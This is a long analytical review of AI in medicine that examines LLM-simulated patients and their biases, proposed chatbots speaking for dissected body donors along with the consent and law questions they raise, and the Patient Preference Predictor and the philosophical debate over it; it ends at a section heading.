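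An earlier German trial helps to separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. In 2024, Brügge and colleagues had 21 medical students interview AI patients over four sessions and gave about half of them AI feedback after each interview. By the end, the feedback group scored 3.60 on a five-point scale of clinical reasoning, and the other group scored 3.02 (p = 0.049). Both groups had interviewed the same kind of patient, so the difference came from the feedback. However, the trial was tiny and the result was barely statistically significant.

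None of this shows that practice with AI patients helps students do better with real ones. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication* (2026), a review of dental education, finds no study that followed learners from AI practice into real encounters, and warns against treating confidence as competence. *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* (2026) describes the evidence that skill with virtual patients carries over to independent assessment as limited and mixed.

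### When simulated users outdid real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with members of the public. It tested chatbots that give medical advice rather than tools for students, but the simulation technique is the same. The study gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

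The Oxford team then ran 300 conversations in which language models replaced the participants, acting as the patient and consulting the same chatbots.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people consulting the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

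The people who used chatbots chose no better than the control group, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Testing these chatbots only on simulated users would not have revealed this.

The simulated users also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the two sets of scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship. Simulated users' results varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and scenario, the ten runs either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one.

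Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but only about a third of participants included one in their answer.

The participants weren't ill and were also acting out a script, and the chatbots date from 2024. Newer models may well play a confused person better. But the experiment undermines the common practice of testing medical AI on simulated patients. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used 500 simulated conversations to test a program that helps to choose antidepressants. The program's top match for a medical concept was right 47.6% of the time when the simulated patient had limited health literacy and 81.9% when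 the patient was proficient. This gap is a useful warning, and these simulated patients vary more than Bean's simulated users did. It would still take an experiment with real patients to show whether those with limited health literacy would fare the same way.

### Stereotypes and caricatures

A model may fill gaps in a patient's story with stereotypes. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), two models wrote patient stories from prompts that differed only in the patient's ethnicity. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in the stories about White British patients and 1,189 times in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. The Afro-Caribbean stories came in two versions, so the average was about 595 mentions per version. Mistral mentioned marijuana 26 times for White British patients and about 39 times per version for Afro-Caribbean patients. A school's choice of model could therefore affect how often its students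 meet a simulated Black patient who uses drugs.

Stereotyping can also come from the designer's rules. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain discharge instructions, builds simulated patients from MIMIC records and assigns each an education level, which controls how much the patient talks and which words he uses. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) treats a stereotype as a combination of bias and homogeneity. Even if people who left school early use simpler words on average, a single rule creates homogeneity by making all the simulated ones talk alike.

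Simulated confusion has a different problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, wanted practice patients with specific impairments, such as poor memory or attention, at adjustable severity. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of instructions and replies, one healthy and one impaired.
2. The researchers run both through the model that will play the patient, record its internal numbers and average the differences. The result is a direction, *v*, that points from healthy to impaired.
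3. As the simulated patient produces each word or part of a word, the system adds *v* to the model's internal state *h* with probability *s*, so *h*′ = *h* + *zv*, where *z* is 1 with probability *s* and 0 otherwise. A higher *s* gives a more impaired patient.

When human therapists interviewed these patients, human judges identified the intended impairment in 82% of conversations, compared with 60% when GPT-5 was simply told to act impaired. In 28% of conversations the judges also saw an impairment that nobody had assigned.

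But a model wrote the examples of impaired speech, because suitable clinical recordings are scarce, so the simulated patients reflect a language model's portrayal of dementia. The judges, who were volunteers from the researchers' own group and their colleagues, found this portrayal recognisable, but a caricature would be recognisable too. When the researchers applied the direction for impaired social cognition, the ability to read other people, and asked the model what a symbol meant, it swore and refused to answer. They took this as evidence that the method had captured disinhibition. A student who practised only with that simulated patient would learn to expect abuse from patients with this impairment.

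The palliative-care simulator *EmoPatient* has the same weakness in its scoring. Another language model rates emotional realism by scoring shock, fear, mental breakdown and mixed feelings from 1 (absent) to 5 (strongly present). A patient who hears that her cancer is worse and calmly asks about treatment scores 1 for shock. With Claude Sonnet 4.0 playing the patient, the Emotion Director raised the breakdown score from 2.44 to 4.61, which the developers count as greater realism. Some patients do break down, but others have expected the news for months. The developers acknowledge that palliative-care clinicians still need to check the results and that people express distress differently across cultures.

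A voice can make a virtual patient seem more lifelike. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) gives an example of instructions for a spoken patient in which her voice should break as if she were holding back tears.

Most virtual patients are too helpful. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counsellors practised on simulated patients and found them mostly motivated and ready to change. Such patients rarely require a counsellor's best skills. One likely cause is that developers train models to be agreeable. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) adds that simulated patients usually tell the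 truth, whereas real psychiatric patients may conceal, exaggerate or say what sounds acceptable. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated three models and found them weak at portraying uncertainty and memory lapses.

### What a student may wrongly learn

Students who practise on such virtual patients may come to expect real patients to answer each question directly, in order, and to mention everything that matters. They may then stop asking a question a second time. They may also learn assumptions about who takes drugs or how dying people behave, and apply them to real patients.

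Defenders of virtual patients can reply that actors caricature too, since an actor who plays a woman with dementia may never have met anyone who has it. Elhilali and colleagues note that actors are expensive, can't cover the full diversity of patients, and are hard to use for cases that involve children, foreign languages or domestic violence. Li and Lebai Lutfi note that students already see a limited range of cases. An imperfect simulation of a rare case may be better than never seeing one.

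This reply is strong for some kinds of practice. A student who is learning which questions to ask about chest pain loses little if the patient is too articulate, and she can interview thirty patients instead of three. The reply is weaker for learning how frightened or confused people behave, because students need to learn that from the patient's manner. A popular model's bad habit also reaches everyone who uses it, many more students than one actor would meet at a single school. But a researcher can count how often a model mentions marijuana and switch to another model, and nobody keeps such a count for actors.

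The students who most need extra practice are those who have met the fewest real patients, and they are also the least able to notice when a simulated patient is wrong. A few sentences about "um" and repetition helped undergraduates to spot GPT-4o, so a similarly short warning from teachers that simulated patients overshare might help medical students to keep asking questions after a real patient stops talking.

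## Proposals for chatbots that speak for body donors

A student who questions a chatbot built from de-identified hospital records never sees the patient. Anatomy students spend months with a real person's body but learn almost nothing about the person. According to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Human touch*, first-year students there are told only their donor's age, gender and cause of death, and some name the donor after a grandparent.

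Jon Cornwall, an education adviser at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Sabine Hildebrandt of Harvard Medical School have described, as a thought experiment, a "thanatobot" that would talk to students while they dissect a donor. The chatbot would draw on that donor's medical records and on anatomy teaching software. The Conversation's *Digital Ghosts* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes such chatbots as hypothetical in education, and nobody appears to have built one as of December 2026. The technology exists, though, and mourners already use thanabots, chatbots that imitate the dead (the name comes from thanatology, the study of death). Those usually learn from a person's texts, emails and social media posts.

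### What it would know and what it would make up

The University of Otago runs its own body donation programme, and the paperwork gives a good idea of what could go into a thanatobot. After a donor dies, the university collects their medication list, discharge summary, specialist reports and scans, as well as their height, weight, ethnicity and occupation.

Suppose a student dissecting a donor finds a pale scar on the wall of his heart. A program with access to his medical records could show her the discharge summary from his heart attack eleven years earlier, the drugs he took afterwards and a scan showing that his heart pumped weakly. She would see a disease, its treatment and its result in the same body. Cornwall and Hildebrandt consider this link between medical history and anatomy a potential benefit. It is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

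Otago Daily Times' *AI may change face of anatomy dissection* imagines a donor who says, "You are now cutting into my heart," and blames its appearance on smoking and fast food. Very little of that speech could come from the donor's medical records. Doctors usually note smoking but seldom fast food, and although they know that smoking damages hearts, they can rarely prove what damaged a particular one. The software alone would supply the first-person voice and its hint of regret. PatientSim's practice patients also make things up, but they play characters whom students can't identify, whereas a thanatobot would attribute its inventions to the donor being dissected.

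Dissection offers a safeguard that virtual patients lack. If the chatbot describes a gallbladder and the students find none, they will know that the record or the model is wrong. But dissection cannot show whether the man was frightened before his operation, blamed himself for his illness or distrusted his doctors. If a student asked about these things, the model would probably give an answer typical of men of his age and occupation.

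### Donors who have already spoken to students

Two donors have come close to what Cornwall and Hildebrandt imagine, and both spoke in their own words.

In 2000 Susan Potter, a 72-year-old disability activist in Denver, called Victor Spitzer's office at the University of Colorado and offered him her body. Spitzer had led the work on the Visible Human Project, which photographed two frozen bodies slice by slice to make a digital atlas. *Susan Potter will live forever* (Newman, 2019) recounts that he asked Potter for her personality and knowledge as well. He planned to record her talking about her life and illnesses, so that students looking at slices of her spine would hear why she hadn't wanted surgery on it and how much it had hurt. Potter inspected the room where the cutting would happen, for 15 years carried a card stating her wishes, and could change her mind at any time. She died in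 2015. Spitzer's team cut her body into 27,000 slices, and he said in CU Anschutz's *Virtual human a living cadaver pushes boundaries of anatomical science* that medical students were already watching her recordings.

Toni Crews, who died of a rare tear gland cancer in 2020, aged 30, was the first person in the UK to donate her body for public display. Channel 4 broadcast her dissection in the documentary *My Dead Body*, narrated by an AI copy of her voice. Respeecher, which produced the voice, trained its software on her phone calls and voice messages. One of her sisters supplied the source voice, which the software turned into Crews's, and the script came from Crews's diary, social media posts and letters to her children. Respeecher mentions Crews's permission for public display and her family's comments on the voice, but not whether she agreed to have her voice copied.

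The reviewer for The Daily Telegraph felt "a visceral connection" with Crews and never saw her as just a corpse. This is only one critic's reaction, but it supports the claim that hearing from donors can humanize them. It also weakens the case for a thanatobot, because a school could get much of this effect from a recording or a letter, and a search tool could tell students about the heart attack in the third person. Only a thanatobot would add unscripted conversation in which the chatbot speaks as the donor, and most of the objections are to that feature.

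### Attachment, taboo and words nobody said

For many students the donor is the first dead person they have seen. Cornwall and Hildebrandt worry that a talking donor could overwhelm them, or that they could form a one-sided attachment to it. The evidence comes from mourners, and Scientific American notes that researchers have completed few rigorous studies of griefbots.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied 26 mourners who had each spent at least a month using a chatbot that imitated someone they had lost. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a participant who showed her simulated grandmother a photograph. The chatbot replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf, and the woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had invented it. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion".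 *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) covers a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than accuracy in making such chatbots feel real.

Anatomy students have no memories of the donor for a chatbot to distort, but for the same reason they are less able to notice its mistakes. The granddaughter at least suspected that something was wrong. A student would have no reason to doubt a well-told story about the donor's fishing trips. If she repeated it to his children at the memorial service that many schools hold, the children would face the same question as the granddaughter.

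Some students also need distance from the donor. In *Re‐humanizing anatomy*, a study of physiotherapy students, several said they had deliberately thought of donors as machines or objects so they could concentrate. Laboratories help students keep this distance. Newman describes how staff keep the head and face wrapped until the end because these parts are most likely to upset people. A chatbot that speaks for the donor might stop students from becoming callous, or it might take away a defence that they need to dissect at all. The interviews can't show which, and the effect probably differs from student to student.

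Cornwall and Hildebrandt note that people in many cultures believe the living should leave the dead to rest. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, points out that a chatbot of the dead may seem less strange to someone who grew up with Mexico's Day of the Dead or Chinese traditions of honouring ancestors. A mourner who dislikes the idea can choose not to use one, but a student would have to ask for another table if the donor at theirs had a chatbot.

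The proposals also raise concerns about the donor's dignity. Barnhart (2025), in *Digitizing Dignity*, argues that a digital twin has no dignity of its own but stands for the dignity of the person it represents, much as donated tissue does. On this view, having the chatbot tell a joke the donor would have hated mistreats the donor, who, unlike a living person, can't object to being misquoted. Cornwall and Hildebrandt fear that the chatbot would become an inauthentic proxy that distracts students from the actual body and from the fact of death.

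Donors had wishes about what would happen after their death, and donation programmes depend on people trusting that such wishes will be honoured. The American Medical Association's brief *Unclaimed bodies in medical education* (2024) cites findings that using bodies without consent makes people less willing to donate. These concerns remain even if some philosophers are right to doubt that anyone can harm the dead, who no longer have experiences.

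### Whether consent to dissection is enough

Anatomists have reason to be careful about consent, because for much of their history they dissected bodies without it. In the 1800s, American states tried to stop grave robbing by letting medical schools dissect bodies that families hadn't claimed, often because they couldn't afford a funeral. This remains legal in most states. The AMA quotes an Ohio law that still exempts travellers from dissection unless they are "commonly known as tramps". In a 2019 study, about 12.4% of 89 responding US schools used unclaimed bodies, and another 6.7% didn't know whether they did. In Texas, 42.9% of medical schools used or may have used them between 2017 and 2021.

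The profession's standards are now much stricter. The International Federation of Associations of Anatomists has called for written consent since 2012, and the American Association for Anatomy updated similar guidelines in 2019. The federation's more recent guidelines also require donors' express consent for the use of their images in commercial products such as textbooks. *Ethical Use of Cadaveric Images in Anatomical Textbooks, Atlases, and Journals* (2025), a response from authors and editors, warns that this could keep such images out of commercial teaching materials. In the University of Otago's *Dignity and respect key to use of images from body donors*, Cornwall said the main considerations were the donors' dignity, what they had consented to and social attitudes to the dead. If a textbook photograph of an unnamed forearm needs separate consent, a chatbot that speaks as the donor surely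 does too.

Sending a donor's medical records to a technology company's language model would probably break Otago's present promise not to pass health information to anyone outside a listed group without consent. The university collects the records to decide how to use the body, and it anonymises health information when the donor dies. It also tells donors that the main use of their bodies is teaching anatomy. A defender could argue that a thanatobot does exactly that, but a donor who read these terms would have no reason to expect a chatbot.

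A form that did cover one would need a separate signature, and refusing it should make no difference to whether the school accepts the body. It would also have to settle the following:

- **The sources.** The donor should choose which records the developers may use, and whether they may add letters, recordings or interviews.
- **The manner.** The form should state whether the chatbot will speak as "I", use the donor's name or copy the donor's voice.
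- **The invention.** Donors should know that the model will produce sentences they never said. Ideally they would talk to a draft, correct it and rule out subjects such as religion or their marriage.
- **The users.** Donors should know which company runs the model, who can talk to it, and whether anyone may sell it or train other models on it.
- **The end.** The school should give a date for deletion, perhaps when it returns the ashes, and name someone who can stop the chatbot earlier.

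The last item matters because digital copies are hard to withdraw. The first Visible Human was supposed to be anonymous, but reporters who learned that he was an executed prisoner from Texas easily identified him as Joseph Paul Jernigan. According to *The Visible Human Project*, by Hildebrandt, Champney and Cornwall, anatomy software still often includes his body.

Even with a good consent form, no donor can approve in advance every answer that a chatbot might give. Potter, by contrast, knew what Spitzer would do to her body and had recorded the words that students would hear. Testing a draft of the chatbot and limiting the subjects it can discuss would help, but people who sign will still be trusting the school with words they haven't seen.

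In most US states, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act lets relatives donate a dead person's body for education unless the person had refused, but it doesn't let them cancel a gift that the person made. In England, only the donor can agree to dissection, in writing and before a witness. Families have also begun to speak through AI likenesses of the dead. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI version of her late brother to deliver an impact statement in court.

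Wales's family spoke once, about their own loss, to a judge who knew what he was watching. A donor's children would be approving months of unscripted conversations between a chatbot and strangers. They may know how their father spoke, but not what he would have told a student about his drinking. It seems reasonable to let relatives refuse a chatbot that the donor never considered, but not to let them authorise one on their own. If the donor tried the chatbot and approved it, the approval should normally stand, though relatives would have a fair complaint if the chatbot revealed an inherited disease they might share.

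### The law on records and likenesses of the dead

In the US, the HIPAA privacy rule protects health records for 50 years after death. During that time, the executor or anyone else with legal authority over the estate can authorise their release. But HIPAA applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers, so a donation programme that treats no patients may not be covered once it holds the records.

Control of a dead person's likeness depends largely on state law. California protects a person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years after death and New York for 40, but only if the person's identity had commercial value. Tennessee protects everybody for at least ten years. These laws mainly restrict advertising, merchandise and entertainment, so they probably wouldn't apply to an unnamed chatbot in a university laboratory, but they might apply to a company selling a recognisable donor's voice.

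In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover the dead, but each country may make its own rules. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. France lets people leave instructions about their data, and Spain lets relatives ask for access or deletion unless the dead person had forbidden it. Medical confidentiality is a separate duty, and in Germany a doctor can be prosecuted for revealing a patient's secrets after the patient's death.

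National law also governs the use of a person's likeness. For ten years after a death, German law requires the close family's consent to publish the person's picture. Few of these laws would apply to a thanatobot that communicated only in text, without the donor's picture, voice or name. The form that donors sign would protect most of them more than any statute.

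## The Patient Preference Predictor: wishes predicted from survey data

The Patient Preference Predictor (PPP) would estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient would have wanted a particular treatment, without speaking as her or anyone else. A doctor or relative would enter facts about her, such as her age, education and religion. The program would base its prediction on a survey of other people and the traits that went with their answers.

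*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) explains how to build the Patient Preference Predictor. Rid and Wendler meant it for cases where nobody knows what the patient wanted and doctors can't tell which treatment would do the patient the most good. In their example, a 57-year-old college-educated woman is unconscious after a head injury and has a less than 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate.

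### The survey behind the prediction

Rid and Wendler planned to put 110 to 130 questions to a representative sample of adults in a country or region. About 83 would ask about the respondent, including their race, income, health, mood, experience of hospitals, and attitudes to religion, politics and death. Six would ask about general goals, such as whether the respondent would accept a shorter life in exchange for a better quality of life. The rest would present 10 to 20 hypothetical situations and ask whether the respondent would want treatment, and how strongly.

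The situations are the hardest part to write. Some older questionnaires named a disease and a treatment, and asked, say, whether someone with Alzheimer's disease would want gallbladder surgery. Rid and Wendler thought this left out what people care about most, so each of their scenarios would specify:

- how impaired the patient's mind is before treatment;
- how burdensome and risky the treatment is;
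- the possible results, from excellent condition to death;
- how likely each result is;
- how long each result would last.

One scenario might describe an unconscious patient who could receive a very burdensome treatment. The treatment offers a good chance of good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition and a slight chance of death. Without it, the patient will receive palliative care and die. These categories allow millions of combinations, but Rid and Wendler expected 10 to 20 to capture the differences that matter.

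Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, gives the simplest version of the calculation, for an unmarried 34-year-old man with a degree. If 90% of such men prefer treatment A to treatment B, the PPP predicts with 90% confidence that he prefers A. A real PPP would need a statistical model to estimate how much each trait shifts the odds, because with 83 questions, hardly any respondent would match a patient on every trait.

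Sharadin leaves open how confident a prediction must be before doctors act on it. If two treatments are otherwise equal, confidence above 50% might be enough, but the threshold could reasonably rise with the severity of the patient's condition. It could also depend on the role a hospital gives the prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists the three roles that Rid and Wendler envisioned. The prediction could inform a discussion, serve as a default that the surrogate can reject, or be a stronger default that only compelling evidence can override.

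### Why it might beat relatives

When Rid and Wendler wrote, nobody had built a PPP, so they argued for its accuracy indirectly. They started from evidence that the average person's preferences predict a patient's choices about as well as relatives do, and relatives are right about 68% of the time. One study had found this among 401 people and the surrogates they had chosen. Another analysis applied a common view about life-saving treatment to 47 scenarios from earlier studies of surrogates and got a similar result. Rid and Wendler reasoned that if the average answer is already as accurate as relatives, a prediction adjusted for each patient's traits should be more accurate.

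They also cited research from many fields, in which statistical formulas did as well as expert judgment in 40% of comparisons and better in the other 60%.

The weak point is the step from predicting the average answer to adjusting it for a person's traits. In the study of 401 people, adding age, education and other traits didn't improve the prediction. Rid and Wendler attribute this to the sample. Everyone was over 65, about 90% were white, about 80% were in good health or better, and about 70% were Protestant. This is a fair explanation, since a trait that nearly everybody shares can't help tell people apart. But the result left their main hypothesis without direct support.

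Rid and Wendler acknowledged other weaknesses. Relatives would have to supply some of the facts about the patient, and a religious son might overstate his mother's faith. People who refuse to think about incapacity are the least likely to leave instructions, and they might also refuse the survey. Some good predictors would go undiscovered because nobody would think to ask about them (Rid and Wendler's examples are owning a pet and liking the colour yellow). Even an accurate prediction could distress a family by stating the probability that it is wrong.

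Hospital managers might also be tempted to adjust the program to free up beds, so Rid and Wendler wanted an independent non-profit to run it and let the public try it online. They estimated that it would cost no more than several tens of millions of dollars to develop and a few million a year to maintain.

### The first working version

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues reported the first PPP built with machine learning in *NEJM AI* in September 2025. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of older people. The models had to predict only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, reproduces the team's summary.

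Starke and colleagues trained three models for different situations. A simple model used demographic data, and a clinical model used information likely to be found in electronic health records. A personalized model added richer information about the individual's preferences.

The researchers tested the three models with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did. This comparison is fairer than one with the 68% average for relatives, which comes from different people answering different questions.

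The choice is much cruder than the ones Rid and Wendler wanted to predict. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analyses what was probably the same question, from the Swiss part of the same survey, and Jox worked on both studies. People had to imagine that their heart or breathing had stopped and say whether they wished doctors to resuscitate them. The question included nothing about their state of mind beforehand, their chance of recovery or life afterwards. An emergency team could learn something about a patient's general attitude to CPR from a model trained on the answers, but the family of the woman with the head injury couldn't learn from it whether she would accept months of treatment.

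Most respondents also thought CPR works much better than it does. Meier and colleagues asked them how likely a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside hospital is to survive and later be discharged from hospital. In Switzerland the chance is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the lowest range, 0 to 25%. Those respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to refuse CPR for themselves.

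Rid and Wendler had insisted that the survey should collect informed, considered preferences, and this result shows why. A model trained on the Swiss answers learns to predict what people say when they overestimate how well the treatment works. It could predict those answers perfectly and still lead doctors to resuscitate patients who would have refused after a frank conversation.

### What 70.6% can hide

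Suppose that 70 of every 100 similar patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A program that always answers "refuse" is right for 70 of them, so its raw accuracy is 70%. It is also wrong for every single patient who wants the treatment. Another program could reach the same 70% while telling the two groups apart reasonably well:

| Program | Correct among 70 who refuse | Correct among 30 who want treatment | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
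|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "refuse" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Uses information about the patient | 49 | 21 | 70% | 70% |

Balanced accuracy separates the two programs. It is the average of the success rates in the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of refusers predicted correctly + share of accepters predicted correctly)

When there are two possible answers, a program that predicts the same one for everyone scores exactly 50%, however many patients gave that answer. The measure gives equal weight to patients who want treatment and patients who don't, which may not be what a hospital wants. Resuscitating someone who would have refused is a different kind of mistake from letting someone die who wanted to live, so doctors should see both success rates as well as the average.

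The summary of the Swiss study gives raw accuracy but neither balanced accuracy nor the share of participants who wanted CPR. Meier and colleagues found that 65.2% of their sample of 1,469 people aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation. If the Swiss study's 1,811 participants were similar, a program that always answered "resuscitate" would have scored about 65%, roughly five points below the best trained model.

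The same assumption limits the balanced accuracy. If 65.2% wanted CPR and the model was right for 70.6% overall, its balanced accuracy must lie between about 58% and 77%, a range that covers very different tools. At 58%, the model would identify everyone who wanted CPR but only about one in six of those who would refuse it. At 77%, it would identify everyone who would refuse CPR but only 55% of those who wanted it.

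The partners' scores need the same treatment. A program that favours the common answer can be more accurate overall than a patient's husband but worse than he is at recognising when the patient's wishes are unusual, which is when a family most needs help.

### Is the group the wrong kind of evidence?

Some philosophers would doubt the PPP even if it passed these tests, because its predictions rest on facts about other people. Sharadin compares it to a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. In a civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, and the 99% figure seems more than enough to show that the larger company's bus hit her. Yet most American courts would not hold that company liable on such evidence. Legal scholars call it "naked"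 statistical evidence because it is about the company's share of the buses, not the particular bus that hit Jane.

Sharadin then imagines a medical equivalent, which he stresses nobody recommends. You have written an advance directive that refuses extensive palliative care in exactly your present condition. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographic profile want it and its ethics board concludes that you must have been mistaken about yourself. You would probably feel wronged, even though people do misjudge their own wishes and the board might be improving your chances of getting what you want.

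Sharadin offers two explanations. The first is that the hospital violates your autonomy by treating your preference as a product of your age and sex, when you formed it for reasons. The second, which he finds more promising, is that the feeling is misleading. He imagines taking wine to a dinner because his host listens to National Public Radio and its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. She may be offended at first, but she has no real complaint once he explains that he only wanted to bring something she would like. He concludes only that anyone troubled by naked statistics in court should be troubled by the PPP as well.

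Neither explanation seems to identify what is wrong in the imagined hospital. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, point out that writing an advance directive is making a decision, as well as giving evidence of what you want. The hospital has therefore overruled a decision, which would be objectionable even if its statistics were excellent. Sharadin considers whether you might care about the directive for its own sake, but he dismisses this as a fetish. Yet the attitude is fairly ordinary, since people expect others to honour a will without first checking whether it matches what most people of their age would have wanted. If the problem is that the hospital overruled a decision, the example does little to undermine the PPP, which is for patients who left no clear instructions.

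The philosopher Stephen John has a different worry, which this reply doesn't answer. He agrees with Sharadin that a trait can predict a preference without causing it, but he thinks it matters which traits the program uses. If a woman grew up in a religious family and later decided for herself that the religion was true, a program that predicts her choice from her faith uses a category that she would use herself. John thinks that predicting the same choice from her age, which plays no part in how she sees herself, doesn't fully respect her autonomy. He would rather have his son choose his birthday present by trying to think like his father than by asking Alexa, even if Alexa is more likely to be right. John doesn't conclude that hospitals should reject the PPP, because getting the treatment you want is also part of autonomy.

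### Does it matter why a prediction is right?

Wendler, E. J. Jardas and David Wasserman answered both philosophers in 2022. The three bioethicists argued that the PPP treats a trait as evidence of a preference, never as a reason for a treatment. For example, being born in the American Midwest might predict a reluctance to have aggressive care, perhaps because more people there hate to burden others. Any decision to withhold such care from a woman born in Ohio would rest on her predicted preference, not on her birthplace.

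They also think the comparison with the bus fails. A PPP would use every available predictor, and relatives who knew that the patient was unusual could overrule it, unless a hospital made the prediction binding. Courts presume that the defendant isn't liable unless strong evidence shows otherwise, but the PPP is meant for cases with no such default, because it isn't clear which treatment is better. The evidence would be most purely statistical for patients who have no family or friends to consult, and for them the alternative is a guess by strangers.

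Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply to John with an invented patient, Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident. She disliked her place of birth and didn't want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The PPP has a 75% chance of matching her choice if it is given her birthplace and a 55% chance if it isn't. Her surrogate would be ignoring one of her wishes if he supplied the birthplace, but they argue that he would still be respecting her autonomy, because the treatment is something that happens to her, while his reasons for choosing it are not.

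They also imagine a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by guessing all your medical choices correctly. Most people would want the spouse to use whatever method worked. Similarly, in a survey they cite, nearly 80% of patients would want a PPP to play some part if it made surrogates more accurate, and 15% would not want it used at all.

They seem to be right that a good prediction needn't insult anybody. But what a prediction is based on matters to the people who have to act on it. If the program predicts that a woman would refuse a ventilator mainly because she is devout, and her daughter knows that she left the church ten years ago, the daughter can discount the prediction. She couldn't do that if the program gave her only a percentage based on forty traits.

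The source of a prediction also affects which patients are harmed by mistakes. The program that always answered "refuse" was wrong about the same 30 patients every time, the ones who differed from their group. A relative may also guess wrongly, but might know that this patient is different. Rid and Wendler's survey includes race, which earlier research links to treatment preferences. If a PPP relied heavily on race, patients who wanted treatment that most people of their race refuse might not get it. This seems to be the strongest part of the complaint about naked statistics, and researchers could partly test it by reporting balanced accuracy separately for each group.

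The size of the benefit also matters. Tilquin's surrogate gains 20 points of accuracy by ignoring the patient's wish, but the Swiss model appears to be about five points more accurate than always giving the same answer. At present, a patient who dislikes the method would therefore lose little by refusing it.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, thinks that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defend the PPP convincingly against earlier objections based on autonomy. He adds the objection that people can have preferences about how others work out their preferences, which he regards as a reason against the PPP, though not necessarily a decisive one. The three had already accepted that a patient's opposition counts against using the PPP, but denied that this is a matter of autonomy. Either view supports asking people in advance and letting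 them opt out, so the disagreement would make little difference in a hospital. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* also calls for restrictions and safeguards in cases where a PPP might threaten autonomy. In 2023, Wasserman and Wendler replied to four critics in *Response to commentaries*.

### Is the Swiss model personal?

John's objection would be weaker against a model that used what a patient cares about. The disagreement over whether the Swiss model does this is partly about names. Earp and colleagues want to build a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4) from a language model trained on the patient's own data. Starke and colleagues call the Swiss model a PPP, but Earp and colleagues call it a "P4-like prototype" and cite its results as encouraging. They find this ironic, since Starke and Jox had criticised the P4.

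Both labels partly fit. One of the three Swiss models goes beyond age and sex by using information about the individual's preferences. But it learned what that information implies about CPR from other people's answers, which is how a PPP works. Rid and Wendler's survey included 18 questions about attitudes and values, so personal information was part of the population-level proposal from the start. The Swiss summary gives only the best accuracy figure, which doesn't show how much the personal information added.

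Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, describe a "race for Px", in which developers pursue ever more personal predictors, assuming that more data will bring them closer to the patient's true wishes. They note that no hospital had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal. The Swiss result is evidence that survey answers can predict a simple choice somewhat better than partners can, but not that a language model trained on someone's emails would do the same.

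## The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor and its critics

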